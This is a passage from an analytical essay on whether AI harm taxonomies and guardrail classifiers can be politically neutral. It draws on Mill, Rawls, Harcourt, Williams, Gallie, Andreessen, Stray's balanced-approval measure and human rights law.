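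Agreement between legal systems is evidence that a rule is not one company's invention. It can't show by itself that the rule is neutral, because many countries have shared laws that favoured one side of a moral dispute, including laws against homosexual acts. The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise, that people recognise the injury whatever their politics.

A rule against threats, like the law of assault, may affect one political side more than the other, so the comparison with assault supports only the claim that the rule is neutral in its aim and justification.

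### Mill's harm principle

John Stuart Mill gave the classic account of when preventing harm justifies interference. He wrote that the only rightful purpose of exercising power over someone against their will is "to prevent harm to others", and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason (quoted in Harcourt, 1999, *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*). Mill meant the principle to restrain social pressure as well as the law, which makes it easier to apply to companies.

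Mill also gave an example that resembles a modern rule on incitement. He thought the press should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the law might punish someone who delivered it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The opinion is political in both cases, and the danger to the dealer justifies the punishment. A model could draw the same distinction by writing an essay against grain merchants but refusing to write a speech for a crowd that the user says is about to attack one.

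However, the harm principle justifies much less than a typical harm taxonomy includes. Of Microsoft's four categories, violence fits it best. Self-harm fits badly when the user is an adult, because Mill ruled out coercing adults for their own good. A developer who wants that category needs another reason, such as concern that people in a crisis may not be choosing freely. The principle also makes it hard to justify restricting sexual content made by and for consenting adults. But users can still write what a model declines to write, so a developer may need less justification for a restriction than a state needs for imprisoning people.

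A rule defended with Mill's own reasons would not be neutral in justification either. Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, pointed out that Mill's liberalism depends on an ideal of individuality that many citizens of a democracy do not share. Someone who values obedience to religious tradition above individuality could accept a rule against threats but reject Mill's argument for it.

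### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls's solution was to look for principles that people could support from within their different religions and philosophies. He called such agreement an overlapping consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* compares the shared principles to a "module" that fits into many worldviews. Its example is religious freedom, which the Second Vatican Council endorsed in 1965 on the grounds of human dignity, as known through revelation and reason. An atheist can defend the same freedom without believing in revelation.

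A rule against threats looks like a good candidate for such a consensus. A Catholic may support it because threats violate human dignity, a utilitarian because they cause fear, and a libertarian because they are a form of aggression. None of them has to persuade the others, and the developer doesn't have to choose between their reasons. Rawls thought this kind of agreement more stable than a truce between rival groups, because each group would still support the principles if it became more powerful. By this test, a conservative who accepts a rule against threats only until conservatives control the platform is not part of the consensus.

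Rawls also requires public reasons to meet standards of evidence that everyone can accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these include common sense, generally known facts and well-established science, but not complex and disputed psychological theories. In a harm taxonomy, a rule against threats meets this requirement because everyone can see why a threat frightens its target. A rule against ethnic jokes would need better evidence to meet it if the rule rested on a theory about how jokes gradually make readers more violent.

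Rawls was writing about states, so applying his idea to a chatbot's rules is only an analogy. He also accepted that an overlapping consensus is not always possible, and he hoped for one only among "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers are willing to live with others on fair terms. A movement that believes in killing its opponents will not find a rule against incitement neutral. Defenders of the core categories can accept this, because they claim neutrality between people who have given up violence as a way to settle political disputes. A later section examines surveys on whether the left and right actually agree about particular harms.

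### A taxonomy that lists politics as a separate harm

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, appears to treat most harms as non-political in its taxonomy. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency wrote it to test chatbots for public services. The taxonomy has three main categories. "Undesirable content" includes hateful, sexual and violent material, insults, self-harm and other misconduct. "Specialised advice" covers legal, financial and medical questions. The third is "political content", which the agency included because political answers might make the public service look biased.

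A separate category for politics implies that the other two are not political, although Goh and colleagues do not argue for this. They say that undesirable content may cause people psychological harm or damage the agency's reputation, and that bad advice may cost people money or injure them, while political content threatens public trust in the agency. One of their examples of a political prompt is a request to summarise the day's session of Parliament, which would hurt nobody. A refusal can count as safe in the agency's tests, so a chatbot that declined to summarise the session could score well. Restricting political content is a sensible precaution for a civil service that has to appear impartial, but it is a different kind of rule from a ban on threats.

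The separation works well for physical violence, which the taxonomy defines as glorifying violence or threatening to injure someone. It works less well for hate. The definition of hateful content includes text that "criticizes" a group on the basis of a protected identity. The agency takes its list of protected characteristics, which includes age, nationality and marital status, from Singapore's law on fairness at work. One example of the milder level of hate is the remark that women should marry rich and stay at home. Few people would defend those words, but many religious conservatives hold a politer version of the view that women belong at home. The taxonomy treats discussion of Singapore's policies on race and religion as political. Its example is a user who calls a group of schools superior for supporting Chinese language and culture, and wants them to get more money. A similar remark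 that criticised another group's schools could count as either hateful or political.

Goh and colleagues do not present their list as universal. They advise organisations to adapt their taxonomies to their own work and, where possible, to base definitions on local law. They note that an aircraft parts manufacturer may care more about technical errors than about hateful content. Their taxonomy therefore shows how one government separates politics from harm, and the separation is most convincing for violence.

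### When both sides plead harm

Harcourt argues that the harm principle can no longer settle disputes because everyone now appeals to harm. He begins with the debate that followed a British committee's 1957 recommendation to stop prosecuting private homosexual acts between consenting adults. The judge Patrick Devlin argued that society could enforce its shared morality through the criminal law. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used Mill's harm principle to reply that an act's supposed immorality was no reason to punish it if it harmed nobody else. The principle had a clear function in that debate because Hart relied on harm and Devlin largely on morality.

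By the 1990s, campaigners for restriction had learned to talk about harm. Chicago neighbourhoods voted to close bars and liquor stores, and the mayor defended the votes by citing home values and quality of life instead of the sinfulness of drink. Officials in New York and San Francisco had moved to close gay bathhouses because of AIDS. The feminist legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon wanted to regulate pornography on the grounds that it injured women. Conservatives have continued to use the harm principle. In *The World Turned Upside Down*, Kaveny (2022) describes her surprise that Samuel Alito, a conservative justice, invoked it in the Supreme Court's decision to overturn the right to abortion.

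Drug policy shows the difficulty most clearly. Reformers wanted "harm reduction", meaning policies that accept some drug use and try to make it less dangerous. Barry McCaffrey, who directed US drug policy, replied that their approach would harm Americans. AI developers face the same dispute when a user asks how to take an illegal drug more safely, because an answer might prevent an overdose or encourage someone to try the drug. Mill's principle lets the developer consider both possibilities, but it doesn't settle which matters more. Harcourt describes the principle as a threshold, and once both sides have met it by pointing to a harm, they need some other value to decide between them. Joel Feinberg, the philosopher who developed the principle in most detail, admitted that legislators would have to weigh such interests by their own fallible judgement.

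One response is to demand better evidence, since much of the disagreement may disappear if safety advice turns out to reduce deaths without increasing drug use. Harcourt thinks this reply overlooks the values already built into judgements of harm. Mill relied on an ideal of human development, Hart on a horror of suffering, and Feinberg on respect for personal autonomy. Feinberg counted a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wronged them. Tahzib explains in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that Raz went further, holding that judgements about harm depend on earlier judgements about people's rights and duties. If Raz is right, a developer cannot first identify the harms neutrally and then work out what rights people have.

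Philosophers disagree about how damaging this is. Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that none of the several conceptions of harm he examines produces a plausible principle. Folland replies in the journal *Utilitas* that the principle can be plausible without a complete and problem-free account of harm. That seems right for easy cases, since a court can convict someone of breaking another person's arm without a theory of harm. Folland's reply helps less with pornography or drugs, where people disagree about what the harm is or how much it matters.

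### Why threats and incitement are different

Harcourt wrote about moral offences such as prostitution, public drunkenness and drug use. When he discusses sex and HIV, he sets aside sexual assault and other acts without consent, which he describes as "classically within the scope of the criminal law". His examples therefore do not challenge the strongest cases for neutrality. A ban on threatening a neighbour takes away some freedom, but no political party argues that this loss is as serious as the neighbour's fear. The same is true of bans on incitement to murder and on sexual material involving children.

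His account of hidden values still applies to these cases. Even the law of assault depends on values, because it must distinguish a punch in the street from a punch in a boxing ring, where both fighters have consented. But supporters of rival parties can agree that consent makes the difference. On this reading, the core categories are neutral because people share the values behind them, and Rawls's account explains this better than Mill's. The next section considers the objection that even words such as "violence" carry contested values.

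The remaining core is small. It includes threats, incitement to violence, child sexual abuse material and help with plainly violent crimes, which correspond to several of Llama Guard's categories. Only part of the usual hate category qualifies, mainly calls for violence against a group. Dorsey's claim about all of Twitter's policies covered far more than this core, as would any similar claim about a whole usage policy.

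Incitement is also harder for an AI model to recognise than it was in Mill's example. Mill said that a mob had gathered outside the corn dealer's house, but a model usually has only the user's request, which may not mention a crowd. If the developer has the model refuse only when the user reveals a violent purpose, it will help write some dangerous speeches. A rule against any speech that might inflame a crowd would cover a good deal of ordinary political rhetoric, and so would fall outside the core.

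## The case that no harm category is neutral

To write even a rule against threats, someone must define a threat and decide to list threats as a harm but leave out other frightening things. Two groups of critics who agree on little else conclude from such choices that all harm categories are political. Critical scholars of technology argue that the categories reflect the outlook of the privileged people who write them. Free-speech critics argue that the categories let progressives suppress opinions they dislike.

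### Who writes the lists

Tarleton Gillespie found that many platforms' guidelines cover the same subjects, but he does not treat that similarity as evidence of neutrality. In *Custodians of the Internet*, he argues that moderation is a central part of what a platform offers, and that companies play down how much they choose when they present themselves as open to everyone. He also observes that their full-time staff are overwhelmingly white, male and highly educated, with liberal or libertarian views. If he is right, agreement between companies is weak evidence that their rules are neutral, because similar people may have written all of them.

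Research on abusive language gives this criticism some support. Banko, MacKeen and Ray (2020), in *A Unified Typology of Harmful Content*, report that no two of the hate speech datasets they reviewed used the same definition. They cite an experiment in which Björn Ross and colleagues showed some annotators Twitter's definition of hate speech and gave others none. The definition made annotators more willing to ban a tweet, but their agreement with one another still reached at best 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.667.

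Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy used an eleven-point definition of racist and sexist attacks and reached much higher agreement between annotators, 0.84 on a similar measure. Precise criteria can get annotators to apply the drafters' view of racism and sexism consistently, but the score doesn't measure how many other people share that view.

Banko and colleagues worked for a company that built moderation software, and they drew their typology largely from the published rules of six platforms. They wanted to replace subjective words such as "hateful" and "toxic" with objective criteria. One criterion rates an attack as severe if its target belongs to a historically marginalised group. Annotators can apply this criterion fairly consistently, but using it means taking a side in a dispute about equality. Supporters of the criterion think the same insult does more damage to people with a history of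 persecution, while opponents think equal treatment means judging the same words in the same way.

### Andreessen's slippery slope

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had sat on Meta's board since 2008, argued against AI safety rules on free-speech grounds in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay published by his firm, a16z. He first conceded that every country bans some content, and that some kinds, such as child pornography and incitement to real violence, are "nearly universally agreed to be off limits".

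He objects that once a company sets up a system to restrict one hurtful word, or an obvious falsehood such as "the Pope is dead", government agencies and pressure groups demand that it restrict more and more. The slippery slope, in his words, "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". Andreessen says that he watched this happen to social media and that the same demands have moved on to AI. AI developers have borrowed from platform rules, which partly supports his claim. He thinks the stakes are now higher because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world", and he warns that "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers" is trying to decide how it operates.

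Gillespie and Andreessen describe much the same people. Critical scholars usually complain that these people overlook harm to women and minorities, while Andreessen complains that they find harm everywhere.

"Inevitability" is too strong, because Meta narrowed its hate rules in January 2025 and Anthropic has dropped its ban on political campaigning. But Meta acted two months after Donald Trump won re-election, which fits a different criticism, that companies adjust their lists to suit whichever side has power. That claim is weaker than Andreessen's about the direction of change, but it equally undermines the idea that the lists are independent of politics.

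In his essay, Andreessen accepts nearly the same core categories as the defenders of neutrality but denies that companies will stop there. Strictly speaking, then, he doesn't claim that no category is neutral. His later statements are more sweeping. In a manifesto that October, he named "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of a campaign "against technology and against life", according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). In a later interview, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than censorship on social media. His firm invests in AI companies, which gives it a financial interest in lighter rules, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

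### Words that describe and condemn

Complaints about today's authors don't settle whether a more representative group could write a neutral list. Philosophers have a more general argument that it could not, based on the words such a list would use. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams used the term "thick concepts" for ideas such as cowardice and brutality, which both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a soldier cowardly reports that he gave way to fear and criticises him for it. "Wrong" is a thin concept, because it criticises an act without describing it.

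"Hateful" and "abusive" seem to be thick terms, which both describe and evaluate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech*, "hate speech" is "more than a descriptive concept", since it also marks speech as a candidate for censure. Brown (2017), in *What is Hate Speech?*, notes that people who think some of this speech has value tend to write "so-called hate speech". They need the qualifier because the ordinary term already condemns whatever it describes.

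This makes the term useful in political fights. Brown mentions two Kenyan politicians, arrested on suspicion of inciting hatred, who each denied the charge and accused the other. Mária Schmidt, a Hungarian historian, compared the term with "class enemy" in 1996, and the Republican senator Marco Rubio warned in 2015 that Americans were close to treating mainstream Christian teaching as hate speech. Brown takes such complaints seriously, but adds that people may also make them to defend indefensible speech.

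A developer would struggle to replace "hateful" with a purely descriptive rule. A rule covering text that compares members of an ethnic group to animals would also cover the remark that a regiment of Gurkhas fought like lions. Limiting the rule to demeaning comparisons would exclude that remark, but "demeaning" is itself an evaluation. Williams expected this kind of difficulty, because he thought that people could not predict how a community would apply a thick concept to new cases unless they understood, at least in imagination, why its members cared about it.

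### Whether anyone can define hate speech correctly

Another argument is that some concepts cannot have a single correct definition. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, used the title phrase for concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores and no judges. Each team's supporters call their team "the champions" because they think it bowls best, but some value speed and others direction or spin. They are still arguing about the same thing, because all the teams learned the game by imitating one admired example. Gallie counted democracy and art among these contested concepts.

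Gallie thought such disputes could be perfectly rational even though no argument would end them. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, distinguishes them from vagueness, which greater precision cures, and from confusion, which analysis resolves, because neither remedy ends them.

Hate speech has several of the features that Gallie listed. It is complex, people apply it to cases that nobody predicted, and each side knows that others use it differently. However, he also required the concept to name "some kind of valued achievement", which hate speech is not. The argument can still hold if the dispute over hate speech results from an older dispute over equal citizenship or free debate, which people do value.

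Brown thinks the term "hate speech" is "systematically ambiguous", meaning that it has many related senses. He compares it to Wittgenstein's treatment of the word "game", which covers activities that resemble one another in various ways but don't all share one feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in summarising Brown's work, calls hate speech essentially contested, which is a different claim.

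If "hate speech" just has several meanings, a developer can say which one it is using, and a critic who has another in mind may only be talking about something else. But if the concept is essentially contested, the developer takes a side by choosing a definition.

The slogan "Arabs out of France", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests against several kinds of definition of hate speech, suggests that choosing a definition means taking a side. The slogan contains no slur, so a definition based on offensive words would not cover it. A definition based on harm would cover it if it is likely to intimidate people. A definition based on the idea expressed could cover both it and the milder "Only French Nationals should occupy France", if the two mean the same thing. A definition based on dignity could cover both for denying some residents equal standing, but it might also cover much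 ordinary political argument. The legal scholar Robert Post, who proposed this classification, says that we have to justify any definition by the results we want from it. People who disagree about immigration will want different results.

A developer has to choose among the meanings of "hate speech" because a harm category can't keep them all. Kuna (2020), in *A Critique of Brown's Concept of Hate Speech*, objects that criminal law needs a definition as close to a single meaning as possible, so that people know what is illegal. Brown accepts that specific legal offences need clear boundaries. Harm taxonomies need them too, because annotators and classifiers have to reach consistent results. Publishing the definition at least lets users see what the company chose. But if the category is still called "hate", a user who breaks a narrow technical rule will take the label as a moral accusation.

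### How concepts of harm widen

Definitions also change. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam found that his discipline had extended its concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice to new kinds of case and to milder ones. Researchers once used "bullying" mainly for repeated aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one. They later applied it to adults at work, and some relaxed the requirement that the aggression be repeated.

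In a harm taxonomy, outward creep enlarges the category and downward creep lowers the threshold. Both can happen without a company editing its rules. If newly hired annotators understand "bullying" more broadly than their predecessors, a classifier trained on their labels will flag more text under the same definition. Haslam's account therefore explains how Andreessen's slope could occur without pressure groups.

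Use of the term "hate speech" has expanded in a similar way. Brown traces the term to a conference at Hofstra University in 1988. The legal scholar Mari Matsuda used it chiefly for racist insults and soon recognised anti-gay speech as similar. People now apply the term to much that is neither racist nor insulting. But Brown doesn't think each new application changes its meaning, because a concept based on resemblances can take in new cases without changing.

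Haslam linked the trend to growing sensitivity to harm and a liberal moral agenda, and was ambivalent about its effects. If he is right about the cause, the trend has favoured one side. That doesn't make the wider concepts mistaken. Someone who believes that psychological cruelty in a marriage was always abuse will see the change as a correction. But someone whose opinions have stayed the same may find that a rule they once accepted now covers something they say, and may reasonably suspect that the rule has moved towards their opponents' views.

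### What a list leaves out

Users may normally ask for anything that no category covers, so leaving a harm off the list permits it. Some critics think a taxonomy's politics are clearest in what it leaves out.

Categories defined by crime can leave out lawful state violence. Llama Guard's violence category concerns violent crimes. A speech urging rebels to shell a barracks would encourage a crime, but a speech urging the government to shell the rebels' town might not, even if the shelling killed more people. Economic harm has a similar gap. The MLCommons list covers nonviolent crimes, including fraud and theft, but not a lawful eviction notice to a family with nowhere else to go. A socialist might say that the list protects property from poor people but ignores what property owners do to them.

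Developers can reasonably answer that legislatures and courts already regulate armies and landlords, and that a software company has no mandate to overrule them. But accepting that answer requires more trust in existing law than a pacifist or a Marxist has, so the omission is political. Whether it is also partisan depends on the country. Where the main parties all accept armies and private landlords, it gives none of them an obvious advantage.

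The argument from omission also needs a limit, because every list leaves out many harms. A critic has to name an omitted harm comparable to those on the list and explain who gains from its absence. Egal and Taskin identified a missing category for children who report abuse. This is a serious gap, but no political side seems to gain from it.

### A Russian guardrail

In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) describe a small classifier, built for Russian users, that labels requests and answers in Russian and English as safe or unsafe. They call several of its 14 published harm categories, including politics and religion, "normative rather than technical", and say that what counts as unsafe within them is "a product decision". They present their taxonomy as one deployment policy, not as a claim about harm in general.

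The policy text given to the model defines unsafe politics as "extremist ops; false authority info; military disinfo", and adds that neutral facts are safe. Its violence category lists kidnapping, sexual assault, robbery, extortion and genocide. The published text doesn't mention lawful war or police violence. Since 2022, Russia has punished what its courts consider false information about the armed forces. Oblakov and colleagues don't mention that law, and their policy doesn't specify whose military it protects. But a claim that soldiers had shot civilians during an operation could fall under military disinformation, while an essay praising that operation would probably match no category.

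Comparisons between taxonomies can hide such differences. The researchers pair their politics category with the MLCommons code for elections. In Llama Guard, that code covers false information about how elections work, which has little to do with an army's reputation.

The classifier handles the normative categories about as well as the others. The researchers tested it on matched harmful and harmless Russian prompts, where a score of 1 means no missed harms and no false alarms. It scored 0.920 on political requests and 0.969 on religious ones, compared with 0.882 on weapons and 0.891 on cybercrime. A model can evidently learn a contested convention as easily as a technical rule. High accuracy means that the classifier reproduces its labels, and the researchers acknowledge that those labels inherit the conventions of their source datasets.

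The published categories also cover only part of what the model learned. Of 192,464 unsafe training examples, 35,013 carry one of the 14 labels. Another 2,948 belong to a fifteenth category that the researchers don't name in the paper, although the public release includes the full policy text. The remaining 80% have no category label. Someone judged each of these examples unsafe, but a reader of the taxonomy can't tell under which rule.

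Oblakov and colleagues advise operators with a different policy to relabel the data and retrain the model, which few small businesses could do easily. Customers of HiveTrace's commercial product, however, can only switch the built-in guardrail on or off and cannot change its rules, according to the company's *Censorship Policies* page. On the same page, HiveTrace promises to block "clearly harmful or unsafe content", a much more confident description than the paper's.

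The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a classifier built by Alibaba's Qwen team, acknowledges that a simple "safe" or "unsafe" label can mean different things under different safety policies. The team added a middle label, "controversial", so that customers could decide such cases for themselves. Neither team claims that every category is equally open to dispute. The Russian researchers contrast normative categories with technical ones, and Qwen's middle label would be pointless if all unsafe content were controversial.

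### From values to partisanship

These arguments establish that harm categories rest on values. To conclude that every category is partisan, the critics also need the premise that political opponents disagree about those values. Opponents often agree, as the law of assault showed. They can agree even when the concept is thick, like "cruel", which a conservative and a socialist can both apply to a man who beats his dog.

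The critics can reply that a shared value can't be used to classify a statement until someone interprets it. Nearly everyone in a democracy says that citizens deserve equal respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people will find "Only French Nationals should occupy France" odious, and many will not. Both groups may sincerely believe in equal respect. A developer classifying the sentence can't appeal to that value, because each group thinks it supports their answer. Disputes over speech and gender raise similar difficulties about what counts as "violence" or "abuse".

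This is a good reply, but it is stronger for cases that need more interpretation. A letter telling a councillor that her house will burn needs almost none, a joke about burning it down needs some, and a speech about who belongs in France needs a great deal. The critics are right that even the letter requires interpretation, but political opponents interpret it the same way, so a rule against it favours neither of them. The reply therefore applies much better to rules on hate and harassment than to rules on threats. Andreessen's exception for incitement suggests that he sees a similar difference.

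Treating all categories as equally political would also weaken the critics' own case. Andreessen thinks a rule against incitement is easier to defend than a broad speech code, and critical scholars think some lists serve minorities better than others. Both judgements assume that lists can differ in how biased they are.

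## The case for approximating neutrality by fair procedure

People who hold this third view accept much of the critics' case, including that no harm taxonomy can be fully neutral. But they think some taxonomies come closer than others, depending mostly on how companies make them, so a developer can still try to write a fairer one.

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI cannot be fully neutral, for several reasons. A moderate answer is also a political position, and declining to take a position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance, which some movements reject. There are also technical obstacles, since training data can reflect the opinions of the people who supply and label it. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that is balanced on average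 can still give one user a slanted answer.

To argue that neutrality can be approximated, they cite Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Raz's example of the war between Ethiopia and Somalia supports this. Uruguay may have no perfectly neutral policy on supplies, but sending troops to fight for one side would be less neutral than withholding a commodity, whichever baseline we choose. We can therefore soundly judge one rule more neutral than another even if no rule is fully neutral.

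### Eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a system's behaviour as a whole, and one to the entire market.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user learns nothing, and refusing only one side's requests is biased |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information instead of an answer | The reply may confuse the user or hint at an opinion |
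| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Answer | Output transparency | A label warns that the answer is biased | The answer can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and comparable topics alike | Answers ignore individual needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leanings | It may entrench those leanings |
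| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's leanings | The model can influence even users who know about them |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users may face contradictory answers and unsafe systems |

They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and find that none does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user control.

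The techniques mainly concern answering political questions, but two transfer easily to harm taxonomies. For uniform neutrality, a developer can swap the parties or religions named in a request and check that the model treats both versions alike. For system transparency, Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on separate scales, such as economic and social questions. It would also describe the model's training data and the teams that built and tested it. A harm taxonomy could carry a similar label identifying who wrote its definitions. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the label.

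Fisher and colleagues' framework is less useful for deciding what counts as harmful. To test current models, they took 30 highly harmful political questions from an existing dataset and treated refusal as the desired response. GPT-4o refused all of them, while DeepSeek's R1 failed to refuse 83%. That makes GPT-4o the better model only if the dataset's creators were right about which questions were harmful. Fisher and colleagues describe their choice of desired responses as subjective.

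### Maximum equal approval

A developer who wants to choose the more neutral of two rules needs a way to measure neutrality. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposes one in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). He calls his standard for an AI model's answers to controversial questions "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side of the debate should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on each side.

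To measure "approval" in this sense, a survey would ask people whether an answer fairly represented their view among others, not whether it was the answer they wanted. Stray modelled the idea on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors should describe a dispute so that all the major participants agree that the text presents their views accurately.

Stray's definition covers answers, but we can extend it to rules by asking people whether a rule takes fair account of their view. Suppose a developer surveys equal numbers of people on the left and right about three definitions of hate speech, with these invented results:

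| Definition | Left approves | Right approves | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 65% |
| Narrow | 62% | 60% | 2 points | 61% |
| Minimal | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 55% |

The two conditions can lead to different choices. A developer who considered only total approval would choose the broad definition, even though half of the right thinks it unfair. If equality were the only condition, the developer would choose the minimal definition, although both sides prefer the narrow one.

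Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, resolve the conflict by applying the conditions in order. They first discard any option if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining options form the Pareto frontier. This step removes the minimal definition, because both sides approve of the narrow one more. The broad and narrow definitions remain, because one side prefers the broad definition and the other prefers the narrow one. The developer then chooses the remaining option with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. This is the narrow definition, which has a gap of 2 points, compared with 30 for the broad one.

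Requiring equal approval can still mean a large loss on one side for a small gain on the other. If 90% of the left and 59% of the right approved of a fourth definition, it would stay on the frontier, but the developer would have to reject it for the narrow one, giving up 28 points of approval on the left to gain one on the right. Stray and colleagues accept that other measures of balance are reasonable, such as making each side's approval proportional to its size. That would suit a large majority but weaken the protection that equal approval gives to a smaller side.

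They tested the idea on AI answers with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues. Participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. On 12 of the 20 issues, an answer that gave each side a short paragraph came closest to maximum equal approval. Across all the issues, these answers scored 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side, on a scale from 0 to 1. On whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, the best answers scored 0.70 with both sides. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval of the balanced answer was 26% lower than their approval of one that took their side.

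The hate speech result is encouraging, but it concerns answers to a question about the law. Such an answer can give each side a paragraph, whereas a harm rule has to determine whether the model writes what the user asked for. People who approve of a balanced essay on hate speech may still disagree about whether a model should write a particular joke.

It is also unclear who the sides are. A definition of hate speech may divide the left from the right, but it may also divide religious people from secular ones, or protected groups from everyone else. If the narrow definition left out Roma people, it could still have the support of 62% of the left and 60% of the right while almost every Roma person rejected it.

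Stray replies that the sides depend on the issue and need not be equal in size, so a small minority can count as a side. But surveys can handle only a few groups, perhaps three to five, and Stray would include only positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people. Choosing the groups may be the hardest part of the method, and someone could manipulate the choice by making a position look more popular than it is. Stray and colleagues suggest using statistics to find the groups in survey data. This might help because, in their results, opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the liberal–conservative divide. A researcher would still have to decide which questions to ask and how many groups to recognise, but could publish those decisions for others to challenge.

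Stray proposes maximum equal approval only as a default for disputes where developers have no better guide, and accepts that they may build moral commitments into their models, such as refusing to give racist answers or help with crimes. Much of a harm taxonomy consists of such commitments, so a developer would have to justify them in another way.

### Human rights law as an outside standard

International human rights law, which no AI developer wrote, could supply that justification. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart ideas of all kinds. States may restrict it only to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. Article 20(2), the incitement clause to which the United States entered its reservation, requires states to prohibit some speech. In *Promotion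 and protection of the right to freedom of opinion and expression* (2019), David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on free expression, wrote that a ban under Article 20(2) must also satisfy Article 19.

Kaye wanted companies to apply the tests that Article 19 sets for states to their own hate speech rules. Legality requires a rule to be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids. Legitimate aim requires the company to identify which of the listed interests the rule protects. Necessity and proportionality require it to show that the rule achieves this aim and is the least restrictive way to do so. For example, if a model could prevent the same harm by answering with a warning, a refusal would fail the last test.

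For the most serious cases, Kaye points to the Rabat Plan of Action, in which UN-backed experts listed six factors for deciding when incitement should be a crime: the social and political context, the speaker's status, intent, the content and form of the speech, its reach, and the likelihood of harm. In the earlier example, where a politician asks a model for a speech in favour of barring all members of a religion from the country, the model can assess the content and form. But it may not know who the speaker is, how many people will listen or what they are likely to do, while a platform can usually find out more.

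This standard would permit more speech than many companies' hate speech rules do. Kaye says the covenant lets states ban declarations of prejudice that involve no incitement or threat only if the ban passes all the tests of Article 19. Companies may restrict more speech than this, but they should explain why in advance.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, used these tests to assess eight AI developers. They treated a detailed public policy as equivalent to a law. Seven developers had hate speech rules, but only Mistral defined precisely which groups its rules protected. DeepSeek banned "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content with little further detail. None of the seven named the legitimate aim behind its rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received credit for necessity, partly because they reported that their models refused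 fewer requests. That was generous, because a lower refusal rate doesn't show that the remaining restrictions prevent any harm.

The eighth developer, xAI, had no hate speech policy, so Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues marked the tests "not applicable". They checked whether a company's restrictions were justified, but not whether it had failed to restrict incitement. A developer could therefore avoid every bad mark by having no rule, which fits Article 19 better than Article 20(2).

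The covenant binds states, not companies, and companies have their own reasons to restrict speech more than it would allow, such as protecting their reputations. The covenant has still influenced companies. According to the legal database CYRILLA, Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation decisions, applies the Article 19 tests to Meta. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) uses human rights law to assess AI models. In 2025, free expression officials from the UN and three regional bodies, including the OSCE (a security organisation whose members include most European states), called for AI systems to comply fully with human rights law.

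States disagree about what the law requires. Kaye notes that the European Court of Human Rights tends to defer to governments that ban blasphemy or the denial of genocide. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, considers general bans on mistaken opinions about history incompatible with it. On that reading, a rule like Mistral's against denying the Holocaust would have to be justified by context and likely harm. Other governments use the covenant's language for purposes that its supporters reject. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) reports that a Turkish court, citing public order, blocked content from xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 for insulting President Erdoğan. China requires AI models to follow "core socialist values" and promotes its approach to AI governance abroad.

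Defenders of the standard can reply that naming a permitted purpose is only one of the tests. A government that cites public order must also show that the insult threatened public order and that no milder measure would have worked. Kaye adds that regional courts cannot excuse departures from the covenant, which gives companies a reason to prefer the UN committee's reading. This is a good answer to governments that accept the covenant in principle and misuse it, but it is less persuasive to governments that reject the covenant's values, or to a German who thinks the committee is wrong about Holocaust denial.

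Fisher and colleagues make a similar assumption about rights. They expected the models they tested to agree with statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without presenting opposing views. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% of them. Treating rights as settled may well be correct, but it is a moral commitment and therefore not neutral.

### Asking the public

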